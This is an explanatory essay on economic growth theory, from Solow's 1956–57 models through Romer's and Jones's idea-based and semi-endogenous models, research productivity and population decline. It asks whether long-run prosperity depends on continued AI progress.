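# Does long-run prosperity depend on continued AI progress? Growth theory, automation and the cost of slowing AI

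## What economists mean by long-run growth, and why they credit technology (1956 to 1957)

Living standards in rich countries have risen for about two hundred years, and economists broadly agree that over the long run they rise because technology improves. Artificial intelligence (AI) may become the main source of that improvement. If it does, would slowing AI stop living standards from rising?

Economists usually measure living standards by gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and divided by the population. The measure leaves out much that matters to people, such as leisure and good health, but long records of it exist, and growth economists most often start with the American one. Charles Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, puts US GDP per person at around $3,000 in 1870 and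 above $50,000 in 2014, in constant dollars. That is nearly a seventeenfold rise, averaging about 2 percent a year. The rate varied somewhat, from 1.76 percent between 1870 and 1929 to 2.23 percent between 1929 and 2007. The Great Depression cut GDP per person by nearly 20 percent in four years, but by 1939 the economy was already passing its previous peak.

Electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the computer all arrived without permanently changing the long-run growth rate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will break this pattern and speed growth up. In slides for a talk of the same name, Jones also describes a "business as usual" scenario, in which AI is the latest in a series of inventions that includes electricity, semiconductors and the internet. Great inventions of that kind may be what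 has kept growth from slowing. Slowing AI would forgo extra growth in the first scenario, but would put the ordinary 2 percent growth at risk in the second.

### Compound growth and stagnation

Growth of 2 percent a year raises incomes more than it might seem to, because each year's growth builds on the growth before it. The number of years an income takes to double is 69 divided by the yearly growth rate in percent (69 is 100 times the natural logarithm of 2), so at 2 percent it doubles in about 35 years. Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, applied this rule to growth between 1960 and 1980. India's income per person, growing at 1.4 percent a year, would double every 50 years, and South Korea's, at 7 percent, every 10. At those rates, an Indian would be twice as well off as his grandfather, and a Korean 32 times as well off.

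In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows at 4.7 percent a year, more than twice the American trend, and one that grows tenfold grows at 16.6 percent. At the usual 2 percent, people become about 35 percent richer in 15 years. Moll and Imas expect that most people who forecast this way will predict much lower growth than people who start from the rate.

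For most of recorded history, income per person hardly grew. In Jones's figures for Western Europe and the United States combined, it rose from about $590 in the year 1 to $1,240 in 1820, in 1990 dollars, so it took about eighteen centuries to double. Between 1500 and 1820 it grew 0.15 percent a year. We call this stagnation, meaning that growth of GDP per person stays at or near zero for decades. An economy that grows at 1 percent when it could have grown at 2 is not stagnating. Its income still doubles in about 70 years, but after 150 years it is only four and a half times as rich as when it started, while an economy growing at 2 percent is nearly twenty times as rich.

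### Solow's model of 1956

Modern growth theory goes back largely to two articles by the American economist Robert Solow, as Boianovsky and Hoover recount in *The Neoclassical Growth Model and Twentieth-Century Economics*. Solow presented a model in the 1956 article and a measurement in the 1957 one. The Australian economist Trevor Swan also published the essentials of the model in 1956. Solow reminded an audience of this half a century later, as quoted in Dimand and Spencer's *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model* (2009).

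Solow was reacting to Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, who had argued that an economy can grow at a steady rate only if the share of income people save equals the ratio of capital to yearly output multiplied by the growth rate of the labour force. If the capital stock is worth three years' output and the labour force grows at 2 percent, people must save 6 percent of income. Harrod and Domar treated all three numbers as fixed, so nothing in their theory would correct a mismatch. A country that saved 5 percent would drift into lasting unemployment, and one that saved 7 percent would drift into a lasting shortage of labour. The theory also seemed to imply that a poor country with spare labour could double its growth rate by doubling its saving rate. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalled finding both implications hard to believe. Economies fluctuated, but sustained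 growth was not rare.

Solow traced the problem to the assumption that every machine needs a fixed number of workers. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, he dropped that assumption and kept nearly all the others.

The model starts with a production function, which is a rule that gives the output an economy obtains from its capital (machines, buildings, roads) and its labour:

Y = F(K, L)

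Doubling both capital (K) and labour (L) doubles output. Adding capital alone brings diminishing returns, because the same workers get less use out of each extra machine. The Cobb-Douglas function, a common version of the production function, sets output equal to K to the power *a* times L to the power 1 − *a*, and economists often take *a* to be about one third. At that value, a worker who makes 1 unit of output with the first unit of capital gains 0.26 from a second, 0.18 from a third and 0.15 from a fourth.

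Next, people save a constant share *s* of income, and the saving becomes new capital. The labour force grows at a constant rate *n*. Write *k* for capital per worker and *f*(*k*) for output per worker. Then

yearly change in k = s·f(k) − n·k

The first term is the new capital that saving provides for each worker. The second is the capital needed to equip new workers as well as existing ones. When capital is scarce, the first term is larger, so capital per worker rises. As it rises, diminishing returns slow the growth of the first term, while the second grows in proportion to capital per worker, until the two are equal at some level, *k**. If an economy has more capital per worker than *k**, capital per worker falls back towards that level. At *k**, capital, labour and total output all grow at the rate *n*, and output per worker stays constant.

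Now suppose the country saves a larger share of its income. In the Cobb-Douglas case, output per worker settles at (*s*/*n*) to the power *a*/(1 − *a*). If *a* is one third, that is a square root, so doubling the saving rate raises output per worker by about 41 percent. Growth speeds up while the new capital accumulates, then falls back to its earlier rate. Another 41 percent would require doubling the saving rate again, and no country can save more than its whole income. Lucas reached the same conclusion with a later version of the model, in which households choose how much to save. In that version, a thrifty society ends up wealthier than an impatient one but doesn't grow any faster.

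The remaining source of long-run growth is technology, which Solow represented by multiplying the production function by a factor A. This factor rises at a rate *g* and raises the output of any given combination of capital and labour. As A rises, *k** rises too, and capital per worker never reaches it. In the Cobb-Douglas case, output per worker eventually grows at *g*/(1 − *a*). (The 1956 article prints a lower rate, but this one follows from the algebra, and Lucas obtains the same.) With *a* at one third, technical progress of 1.33 percent a year produces growth of 2 percent. The extra growth comes from capital, because a more productive economy saves and invests more in absolute terms.

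In the model, if technical progress stopped altogether, growth in output per worker would fade to zero as the gains from accumulating capital ran out. If progress only slowed, growth would settle at a lower rate that was still above zero. A halt to AI would therefore end long-run growth only if nothing else improved technology, which is a strong claim that needs its own evidence.

Solow worked out an exception as one of his examples. In some production functions, capital can produce a little output without workers, and the return on additional capital falls but never drops below a certain floor. If the saving rate multiplied by that floor exceeds the growth rate of the labour force, output per worker rises indefinitely, even without technical progress. Whether returns have such a floor depends on how far machines can replace workers.

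### Level effects and growth effects

In Solow's model, a change in the saving rate has what economists call a level effect. It makes an economy richer or poorer than it would have been but leaves its long-run growth rate the same. A change in the rate of technical progress has a growth effect. It changes the long-run growth rate, so the gap between the economy's income and what it would have been keeps widening.

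Suppose a country has an income of 100 per person, growing at 2 percent a year. In one case it rebuilds its ports, which makes everyone 10 percent richer at once but has no effect on growth after that. In the other, its growth rate rises permanently to 2.5 percent.

| Years from now | No change | Level effect (10 percent richer at once) | Growth effect (2.5 percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
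| 10 | 122 | 134 | 128 |
| 20 | 149 | 163 | 164 |
| 50 | 269 | 296 | 344 |
| 100 | 724 | 797 | 1,181 |

For nearly twenty years, the ports raise income by more than the extra half point of growth does. After a century, the ports still add 10 percent to income, while the extra growth adds 63 percent. Level and growth effects are harder to tell apart in real cases. A higher saving rate has only a level effect, but growth stays above its long-run rate for years while the economy adjusts. Someone with only a decade of data could mistake this for a growth effect.

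### The accounting of 1957

In the model, lasting growth requires better technology, but the model does not show how much of an actual economy's growth came from technology and how much from accumulating capital. Solow tried to measure this split for the United States between 1909 and 1949 in his second article, *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function*.

Nobody can observe A directly, so Solow obtained it by subtraction. Output per hour of work can rise because each hour has more capital to work with or because A has risen:

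growth of output per hour = growth of A + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour)

The calculation uses capital's share of income to measure how strongly output responds to capital. This assumes that firms pay for capital what an additional unit of it adds to output. If output per hour grows by 2 percent, capital per hour grows by 1 percent, and owners of capital receive 30 percent of income, then capital accounts for 0.3 percentage points of the growth, and the other 1.7 points are attributed to A.

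Solow ran this sum year by year on figures for the private economy outside farming. He reduced the capital stock each year by the unemployment rate, a rough allowance for idle machines. Over the forty years, output per hour rose from about 62 cents to $1.275 in constant prices, while A rose by about 80 percent. Without the rise in A, the same growth in capital would have brought output per hour to only about 70 cents. Capital had thus contributed some 8 cents of the 65-cent increase and technical change 57 cents, or about seven eighths. (Correcting some slips of arithmetic in the article raises the share to around 90 percent.)

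Solow called the result startling and said he had expected capital to count for more. He noted that Solomon Fabricant, at the National Bureau of Economic Research, had found a similar split for a slightly earlier period. Later data show much the same. In Jones's accounts of American private business from 1948 to 2013, output per hour grew 2.5 percent a year, and 2.0 points of that, or 80 percent, came from what economists now call total factor productivity (TFP). TFP is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, and economists use it as a measure of technology and efficiency. Unlike Solow, Jones counts changes in the make-up of the workforce, including better education, separately from TFP, at 0.3 points a year, and credits TFP with the capital that firms install because productivity has risen, in keeping with the 1956 model.

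### What the residual leaves unexplained

The residual is calculated by subtraction, so it includes every source of growth that wasn't subtracted. Moses Abramovitz, another early investigator, called it a measure of our ignorance. Solow used "technical change" to mean anything that let the country produce more from the same hours and machines, including better schooling or workers leaving poor farms for factories.

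Edward Denison spent years breaking the residual into its components. Solow reported Denison's estimates for 1929 to 1982, when output per person employed grew 1.7 percent a year. Denison credited 64 percent of that growth to advances in knowledge and 30 percent to education, with other influences partly cancelling out. Technology in the narrow sense is still the largest item in these estimates, but its share is well below seven eighths.

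Capital and technology are also hard to separate because much new technology can enter production only as part of new equipment. A factory that buys no new machines gets little from better machine design. If this is common, investment matters more than the accounting suggests, at least for how quickly an economy adopts existing inventions. The evidence Solow had in 1987 was mixed. Denison had found that the idea explained nothing extra. Edward Wolff, comparing seven rich countries between 1880 and 1979, found that those that invested faster also had faster TFP growth. Solow preferred Wolff's reading but granted that rapid technical progress might have attracted the investment, or that a third factor might have caused both.

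Other critics, including Herbert Simon and Paul Samuelson, objected to the whole procedure. Wages and profits add up to output by definition, so the residual will always equal a weighted average of growth in hourly pay and growth in the rate of profit, whether or not a well-behaved production function generated the data. If they are right, the seven-eighths figure cannot test Solow's theory, because the calculation assumes the theory is true. Solow himself asked readers to take such results as pointing to a qualitative truth and perhaps some orders of magnitude, which seems about as much as they can support.

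None of this work explains where technical progress comes from. According to *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*, a history of research on invention, Solow knew that technical progress might have economic causes. His model nevertheless took its rate as given, and neither article explains how a government might raise or lower *g*.

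## Growth theory explains where technology comes from (1986 to 1995)

Inventing takes time and money, and most firms that pay for it hope to earn the money back. The American economist Paul Romer built growth models around this observation in 1986 and 1990, and the second won him a Nobel Prize. In the 1986 model, knowledge grew in fixed proportion to physical capital, so a tax credit for machinery automatically sped up invention too. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) separated the two decisions by letting people choose how much to invest in new designs. Its results followed largely from the fact that any number of people can use the same design at once, which isn't true of a machine.

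### Why ideas differ from machines

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it does not limit anyone else's. A design is non-rival because any number of factories can use it at once, and copying it takes almost no work compared with creating it. Machines are rival because each can serve only one factory at a time. Skills are rival too, since someone who knows how to add can't be in two places at once, and teaching a second person to add takes as much work as teaching the first. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives the example of a million office workers, who need a million computers but can all use one spreadsheet program. Income per person therefore depends on the amount of capital per person and on the total stock of ideas, rather than the number of ideas per person.

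Romer illustrated what this does to output with a maker of hard disks. Its engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 drives a year. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles production, and the firm can reuse the old design. If the engineers had instead spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive that the same two factories could make, all the inputs would be double those of the original single factory, but the storage produced would triple, from 2 million megabytes a year to 6 million. More generally, doubling people and capital doubles output, and doubling ideas as well more than doubles it.

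Non-rivalry also makes invention hard to fund. Competition pushes the price of a disk drive down towards the cost of making one more, which leaves nothing to pay the engineers who designed it. A firm will pay for a design only if it can charge more than that cost, so inventors in Romer's model get patents. A patent stops rivals from making the product, but they can still study the design and learn from it. Inventors therefore earn money from the products their designs make possible, but not from making later research easier.

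### Romer's growth equation

Economists call an equation for how much new technology a given research effort yields an idea production function. Romer's was

yearly change in A = δ × R × A

Here A is the stock of designs, R is research effort and δ measures how productive research is. Romer measured R by researchers' education and training, but a count of researchers is enough if their training stays the same. A appears on the right side of the equation because researchers build on earlier designs, so an engineer today invents more than an equally trained engineer did a century ago.

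Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ × R. If a million researchers produce growth of 2 percent a year, growth stays at 2 percent as long as there are a million of them. Two million would produce 4 percent, and half a million would produce 1 percent. Output per person grows at the same rate as A, so any lasting change in research has a growth effect. Romer concluded that markets left alone do too little research, and that a research subsidy would raise growth permanently. The equation also implies that a lasting cut in research would lower growth permanently.

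In 1992, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published another version of the theory, *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*, in which each innovation improves a product by a fixed percentage and takes the market from whoever sold the older one. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain that this discourages research because innovators earn profits only until someone overtakes them. The faster they expect progress to be, the less an innovation is worth to them. Growth still rises in proportion to research effort, as in Romer's model.

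Both versions require researchers' productivity to rise in exact proportion to the number of past ideas. If it rose any less, a fixed number of researchers would produce slower and slower growth. Romer acknowledged that this made unlimited growth more of an assumption than a finding. He chose the proportional relationship partly to keep the algebra simple and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were running out.

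### Jones's objection

Economists can test the prediction of Romer's equation because the number of researchers has grown so much. In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Jones (1995) reported that the United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. Japan had about 120,000 in 1965 and more than 400,000 in 1987. Yet TFP growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan.

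American income per person had grown just as steadily. Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who drew a trend line through the previous half century of GDP per person and extended it to 1987. The forecast would have been only about 5 percent too high.

Yearly growth rates vary widely, so their averages are imprecise. When Jones compared 1880–1929 with 1950–1987, the margin of error allowed for a rise in average growth of up to 1.88 percentage points. But if growth were proportional to research, a fivefold rise in researchers would have raised it from about 2 percent to about 10 percent, far more than that margin allows. The sharing of ideas between countries doesn't explain the discrepancy either, because the number of researchers rose sharply in all four countries, and so did their total.

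Jones also tested older models, such as Romer's 1986 model, in which investment in capital drives growth. In rich countries, a permanent rise in investment raised growth for eight to ten years at most, which is a level effect in Solow's terms.

### Semi-endogenous growth

In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, also from 1995, Jones kept Romer's profit-seeking researchers but changed the idea production function. With a further allowance for duplicated work, it reads

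dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ

where dA/dt is the rate at which new ideas arrive. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, and at lower values they produce fewer than that. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. At φ = 1, we are back with Romer. Between zero and one, past discoveries help, but less than proportionally. Below zero they are a hindrance, perhaps because people found the easy ideas first. Jones assumed only that φ is less than one.

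Dividing by A again gives the growth rate of ideas:

growth of A = δ R^λ / A^(1−φ)

For this rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. If research input grows at a rate *n*, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

long-run growth of A = λn / (1 − φ)

Suppose λ = 1 and φ = −2, which Jones's later work finds roughly consistent with American data. The formula becomes *n*/3, so research input growing at 6 percent a year sustains 2 percent growth in ideas, and research input growing at 3 percent sustains 1 percent. If ideas grew faster than the formula allows, the bottom of the fraction would grow faster than the top, and growth would slow. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this adjustment need not be smooth, because an economy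 can swing between high and low innovation if existing knowledge makes discovery hard enough. Its numerical examples, though, are meant as a stress test of the theory.

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research produces the growth, but growth lasts only if research input keeps increasing. A constant number of researchers still produces new ideas, but at a falling rate. In the example, if research input stopped growing while ideas were growing at 2 percent, their growth would fall to 1 percent after about 17 years and to 0.5 percent after 50. A country can increase research for a long time by moving people into it, but it can't move more than its whole workforce, so *n* eventually can't exceed population growth.

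Better training could in principle substitute for more researchers, but Jones doubts that it can do so indefinitely, because people spend a limited number of years in education. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, 20 years of schooling raises every generation's productivity by the same amount. For training to keep research input growing, the amount each generation learns per year of study would have to rise in proportion to what its parents knew, and Jones finds essentially no evidence of that.

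### A permanent 10 percent cut in research

Two hypothetical economies both grow at 2 percent a year. The first follows Romer's equation with constant research. In the second, λ = 1, φ = −2 and research input grows at 6 percent a year. Each then cuts research by 10 percent and keeps it 10 percent below what it would have been.

Growth at first falls to 1.8 percent in both economies. In Romer's economy it stays there. In the semi-endogenous economy, finding fewer ideas leaves A lower than it would have been, which makes the next discovery a little easier. Growth therefore climbs back towards 2 percent, and income settles at 0.9^(λ/(1 − φ)) of its old path. The exponent here is one third, so the permanent loss is about 3.5 percent.

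| Years after the cut | Income lost, Romer | Income lost, semi-endogenous |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 18.1% | 3.4% |

These figures leave out what the former researchers produce in their new jobs, which is very little compared with the whole economy's output. According to Jones (2002), only about three quarters of 1 percent of American workers were in research and development in 1993, triple the 1950 share, so a 10 percent cut in researchers would move fewer than one worker in a thousand.

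The two economies are almost impossible to tell apart for the first five years, and recessions, wars and oil shocks would make the difference even harder to see in real data. Growth also depends on research done worldwide. Jones points out that Luxembourg and Singapore do not grow only on ideas from their own laboratories, so a country that cut research while others did not would probably lose less than the table shows.

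### How defenders of fully endogenous growth reply

Semi-endogenous models imply that no research policy can change the long-run growth rate, a conclusion many growth theorists dislike. In the late 1990s, several found a way to let policy affect long-run growth without predicting that growth accelerates as population rises. Young (1998), in *Growth without scale effects*, suggested that a larger market might support more varieties of similar products, such as more types of contraceptive. Each variety needs its own research to keep improving. If the number of products grows in proportion to population, research per product stays constant, and so does growth. In most of these models, cutting the share of people in research by 10 percent lowers research on every product and slows growth permanently.

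Jones (1998), in *Growth*, objected that this works only if the number of products rises in exact proportion to population. If it rises more slowly, research per product increases and growth accelerates again. If it rises faster, research per product falls, and long-run growth again depends on population growth. New ideas must also be proportional to past ones, as Romer assumed. Jones's own model relies on an exact proportion too, since population grows at a steady rate only if births are proportional to the number of people. He defends this by arguing that people, like bacteria, do reproduce in proportion to their numbers.

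A more damaging problem emerged in 2020, when Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues found that even individual products and technologies need ever more research to keep improving at the same rate. The most recent reply, *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026), accepts that finding. In its model, firms gradually run out of ways to improve a product, but newcomers replace it with one that has room for improvement. For example, makers of film cameras had used up most of the possible improvements when the digital camera made new ones possible. In a simple calibration to American data, a 10 percent subsidy for improving existing products adds almost half a percentage point to long-run growth, while ending population growth lowers growth only from 2 percent to 1.78 percent.

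The optimism depends on newcomers starting at a quality proportional to the current average. Some evidence supports this, since newer American factories tend to be more productive than older ones were when they opened. But if newcomers started from a fixed level, the model would become semi-endogenous. Even as the model stands, not every research subsidy raises growth. Subsidising the search for entirely new products lowers growth, because more competitors make improvements less profitable. A uniform subsidy for all research and development leaves long-run growth unchanged, and by the same logic a uniform tax would too.

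Philip Trammell raises a different objection to the models in which products multiply. In *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation*, he observes that nearly all of them imply the world could grow enormously faster by concentrating its researchers on a few products. A later working paper, *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), estimates that permanently cutting variety to early modern levels would be worth about as much as a hundredfold rise in income. It seems unlikely that everyone has overlooked an opportunity of that size. A model can avoid this implication by assuming that extra researchers soon stop speeding up progress on a given product, and Aghion and colleagues cap how fast quality can rise. Trammell doubts, on empirical grounds, that returns diminish so severely.

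If experiments have to follow one another and the world is already close to such a ceiling, with nearly as many researchers as it can use, the 10 percent cut would barely slow growth. Economists can't easily rule this out because, as Trammell and Korinek note, they can estimate the ratio of λ to 1 − φ from the data much better than either number separately.

Comparisons across countries have not settled the dispute. In *New results and a model of scale effects on growth*, Luintel and Pourpourides (2026) find that scale affects growth in emerging economies but not in developed ones. This is further evidence against Romer's original equation at the technological frontier, but it does not favour any one of the later theories. Aghion and colleagues consider the remaining question nearly untestable for now because economies can adjust so slowly. Trammell's best guess is that progress gets harder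 as technology advances, and that this explains most of the long decline in progress per unit of research. The evidence seems to favour that view. If it is right, growth would probably recover eventually from a lasting cut in research, but people would be left poorer than they could have been. A permanently lower growth rate remains possible.

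## Reasons to expect growth to fade without AI (1973 to 2026)

American productivity has grown slowly for most of the past fifty years. Output per hour of work rose by nearly 3 percent a year in the quarter century after the Second World War, and by roughly half that between 1973 and 1995. Computers and the internet then brought a revival, but it did not last. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey 2026) puts growth at about 3 percent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) finds the same slowdown in total factor productivity, which grew 1.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2003 and 0.6 percent from 2003 to 2022. Growth in income per person slowed less over the half century, partly because women took up paid work and a larger share of the population had jobs.

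GDP may undercount internet search and social networks, since people pay nothing for them. To check whether this explains the slowdown, Jones looked at manufacturing, where economists traditionally think they measure output best. The slowdown there was worse. TFP growth fell from 1.6 percent a year to 0.4 percent, and after 2005 there was almost none.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the earlier fast growth came from inventions that nobody can repeat. He says electricity, running water, the car and modern medicine transformed daily life between 1870 and 1970. He also expects an ageing population, stalled education and rising inequality to hold back most people's incomes further. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), Tyler Cowen of George Mason University also argues that America has used up its easy gains, such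 as those from cheap land and from educating clever children who would once have had little schooling. But he expects new breakthroughs to end the slowdown eventually. One revival in fifty years is consistent with either view. Productivity kept growing even in the weak years, so it has slowed since 1973 but not stagnated.

### How much research each gain requires

Gordon and Cowen both think easy gains have become scarce. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tried to measure how scarce. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of productivity divided by the effective number of researchers. To get that number, they divided research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. If growth is 2 percent with 100 researchers and still 2 percent with 200, research productivity has halved. In Romer's equation, research productivity is constant.

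Across the US economy, research effort rose more than twentyfold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth stayed level or fell. At the average rate of decline in research productivity, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same pace.

The economy-wide figures could reflect a shift towards industries where progress is harder, so Bloom and colleagues also studied single technologies. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers sustained this growth of 35 percent a year from the early 1970s into the 2010s, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. Research productivity also fell for crop yields (corn, cotton, soybeans and wheat), for reducing deaths from cancer and heart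 disease, and within individual firms.

Each doubling in quality makes further progress much harder in some of these fields than in others. Jones measures this with β, which equals 1 − φ in the semi-endogenous model. If researchers do not duplicate one another's work, each doubling multiplies the research needed for the next 1 percent improvement by 2 to the power β. For chips β is about 0.2, so each doubling of density raised the requirement by only about 15 percent, and it took some twenty doublings to get near the eighteenfold increase. For corn and soybeans β is around 6 or 7, so after yields double, the next 1 percent takes at least 64 times as much research. For the economy as a whole β is near 3, which means eight times as much research after each doubling of TFP. Chips are the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, but their research requirement rose the least per doubling,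 and they needed so many more researchers because they improved so much.

VoxEU's *Ideas aren't running out, they are getting more expensive to find* compares research to drilling for oil in ever harder rock. Ideas might suddenly become cheap to find for decades, but history gives little reason to count on it.

### Patents and the growth they bring

Bloom and colleagues inferred ideas from growth, which works only if a given increase in ideas always produces the same growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dropped that assumption. They linked American patents to Census Bureau records of every private firm with employees from 1977 to 2021, which let them examine separately how research turns into patents and how patents turn into growth.

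Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among publicly listed firms, which many earlier researchers had relied on, but even there breakthrough patents and citations per dollar rose. A firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent obtained about 2.6 percent more patents at the start of the period and 4.8 percent more at the end. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. But the growth that patents did not explain declined, and the part of it common to all firms was especially low after 2002. Fort and colleagues do not identify the cause, which might be regulation or a change in competition.

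These results are evidence against Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy, which implies that past discoveries make new ones harder to find. They are weaker evidence that growth could continue without continual increases in research. That would require patents per researcher to rise in proportion to the stock of ideas, as Romer assumed. Fort and colleagues also relate a firm's growth to the percentage increase in its patents, so by their measure a firm with 1,000 patents needs 100 new ones to match the growth that a firm with 10 gets from one.

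Patents also cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and unpatented ideas might be getting harder to find. They suggest that part of the missing growth may also be due to firms gaining less from one another's discoveries, which would be a problem with how ideas spread rather than how they are discovered.

Other economists accept that research productivity has fallen but think the cause may be temporary. Klüppel and Knott, whose work is described in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024), estimate that φ is between 1.02 and 1.24, high enough for a constant number of researchers to keep growth going. They suspect that too much effort now goes into research and too little into development, and that firms have become worse at managing both. Liu and Ma estimate that misdirected research has reduced annual growth by about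 0.68 percentage points since the 2000s. Ekerdt and Wu, cited by Fort and colleagues, argue that as research expands it draws in people less suited to it, which temporarily lowers average output per researcher.

If one of these explanations is right, better policy or management could revive growth without new technology. How much AI could help also depends on what is holding growth back. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, notes that if the main constraint is low gains per researcher, a large supply of artificial researchers is the obvious remedy. They would help less if the main constraint is something else.

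### Sources of growth that cannot last

Income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year while research productivity fell. Jones attributes this mainly to changes that raise income for decades but must eventually stop. These changes have what we earlier called level effects, but the effects arrived so slowly that they looked like permanent growth. He roughly divides the 2 percent growth in the United States since the 1950s as follows.

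| Source | Percentage points a year | Why it must end or slow |
|---|---|---|
| Rising education | 0.5 | People can spend only so many years in school |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share cannot pass 100 percent |
| Better use of talent | 0.3 | The gain ends when the barriers are gone |
| Larger share of people in research | 0.7 | The share cannot pass 100 percent |
| Growing population | 0.3 | Birth rates are falling |

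Average schooling rose by almost a year per decade during the twentieth century, and an extra year makes a worker about 5 percent more productive, which gives the education figure of 0.5 percent a year. The share of Americans in work rose from around 55 to 62 percent after 1950, mainly because more women took jobs.

Better use of talent means that fewer people were shut out of work they could do well. Sandra Day O'Connor, later the first woman on the Supreme Court, finished third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952, and the only job she could get in a private firm was as a legal secretary. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60 percent in 2010. Jones and three co-authors estimated that the fall in discrimination behind this change added about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. Jones used that figure in the accounting,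 though he stresses that it is uncertain.

That leaves 1 point a year for new ideas. Jones assumes that 1 percent more research eventually raises income by a third of a percent. A labour force growing at 1 percent a year would then contribute 0.33 points, and the remaining 0.67 must have come from the rising share of people in research. If the effect were half a percent instead, labour force growth would have contributed 0.5 points, and long-run growth would be correspondingly higher. Nobody can measure this effect precisely, because much inventive work is missing from research statistics, including most work on starting new businesses.

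Once the temporary sources of growth run out, only population growth remains, and it raises incomes by about 0.3 percent a year. At that rate, incomes take some 230 years to double, so most people would notice little improvement in their lifetime. This is only twice the growth rate of Western Europe and the United States between 1500 and 1820.

Some of the slowdown has already begun. Americans born in the 1970s spent almost 14 years in education, twice as long as those born in the 1880s, but later generations have not stayed in school longer. As older, less educated workers retire, the workforce's average years of education will rise a little more and then level off. Growth in research employment has also slowed in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 4.1 percent a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.8 percent a year between 2003 and 2018. Including China and Russia removes most of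 that slowdown, but some Chinese research helps China catch up with existing technology rather than developing new technology.

Many more people could also become researchers. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work in research. As China, India and other countries develop, Jones can imagine the number of researchers rising three- to sevenfold, which would eventually raise incomes by 44 to 91 percent. If half of that gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to yearly growth. More inventors could also come from among women, who made up less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016. Brouillette, an economist who studied patent records, estimates that removing the barriers women face could add up to 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth over the next century. Jones accepts that the old trends could continue for another 50 or even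 100 years. His accounting is a strong argument that growth of 2 percent has to end without some new source of ideas, but a much weaker argument for any particular date.

### A shrinking population

Even 0.3 percent a year depends on a growing population. Women need to have slightly more than two children each, on average, to keep the population constant. The UN estimated fertility for 2015 to 2020 at 1.7 children per woman in high-income countries as a group and in China, 1.4 in Japan, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. The world average was still 2.5. In 2024, the UN projected that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline.

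Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out how a lasting population decline would affect growth. In Romer's equation, growth is proportional to the number of people looking for ideas. If growth starts at 1 percent and the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, the growth rate also falls by 1 percent of itself each year. Future growth then adds up to a finite total, and income levels off at 2.7 times its starting value. In the semi-endogenous model, new ideas also become harder to find as the number of researchers falls, so growth fades faster and income levels off only 60 to 90 percent above where it began. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, because living standards stop rising while the population shrinks towards zero.

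His equations also show how quickly growth fades when population merely stops rising. The table uses a β of 3 and starts with growth of 1 percent a year, roughly the average for American TFP over the past half century. It assumes that the number of researchers changes in proportion to population and that the other temporary sources of growth have ended.

| Population change per year | Growth after 25 years | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years | Income after 100 years | Highest income ever |
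|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1% | 0.69% | 0.56% | 0.44% | 1.8 times today's | No limit |
| None | 0.57% | 0.40% | 0.25% | 1.6 times | No limit |
| −0.5% | 0.52% | 0.33% | 0.18% | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| −1% | 0.47% | 0.28% | 0.13% | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |

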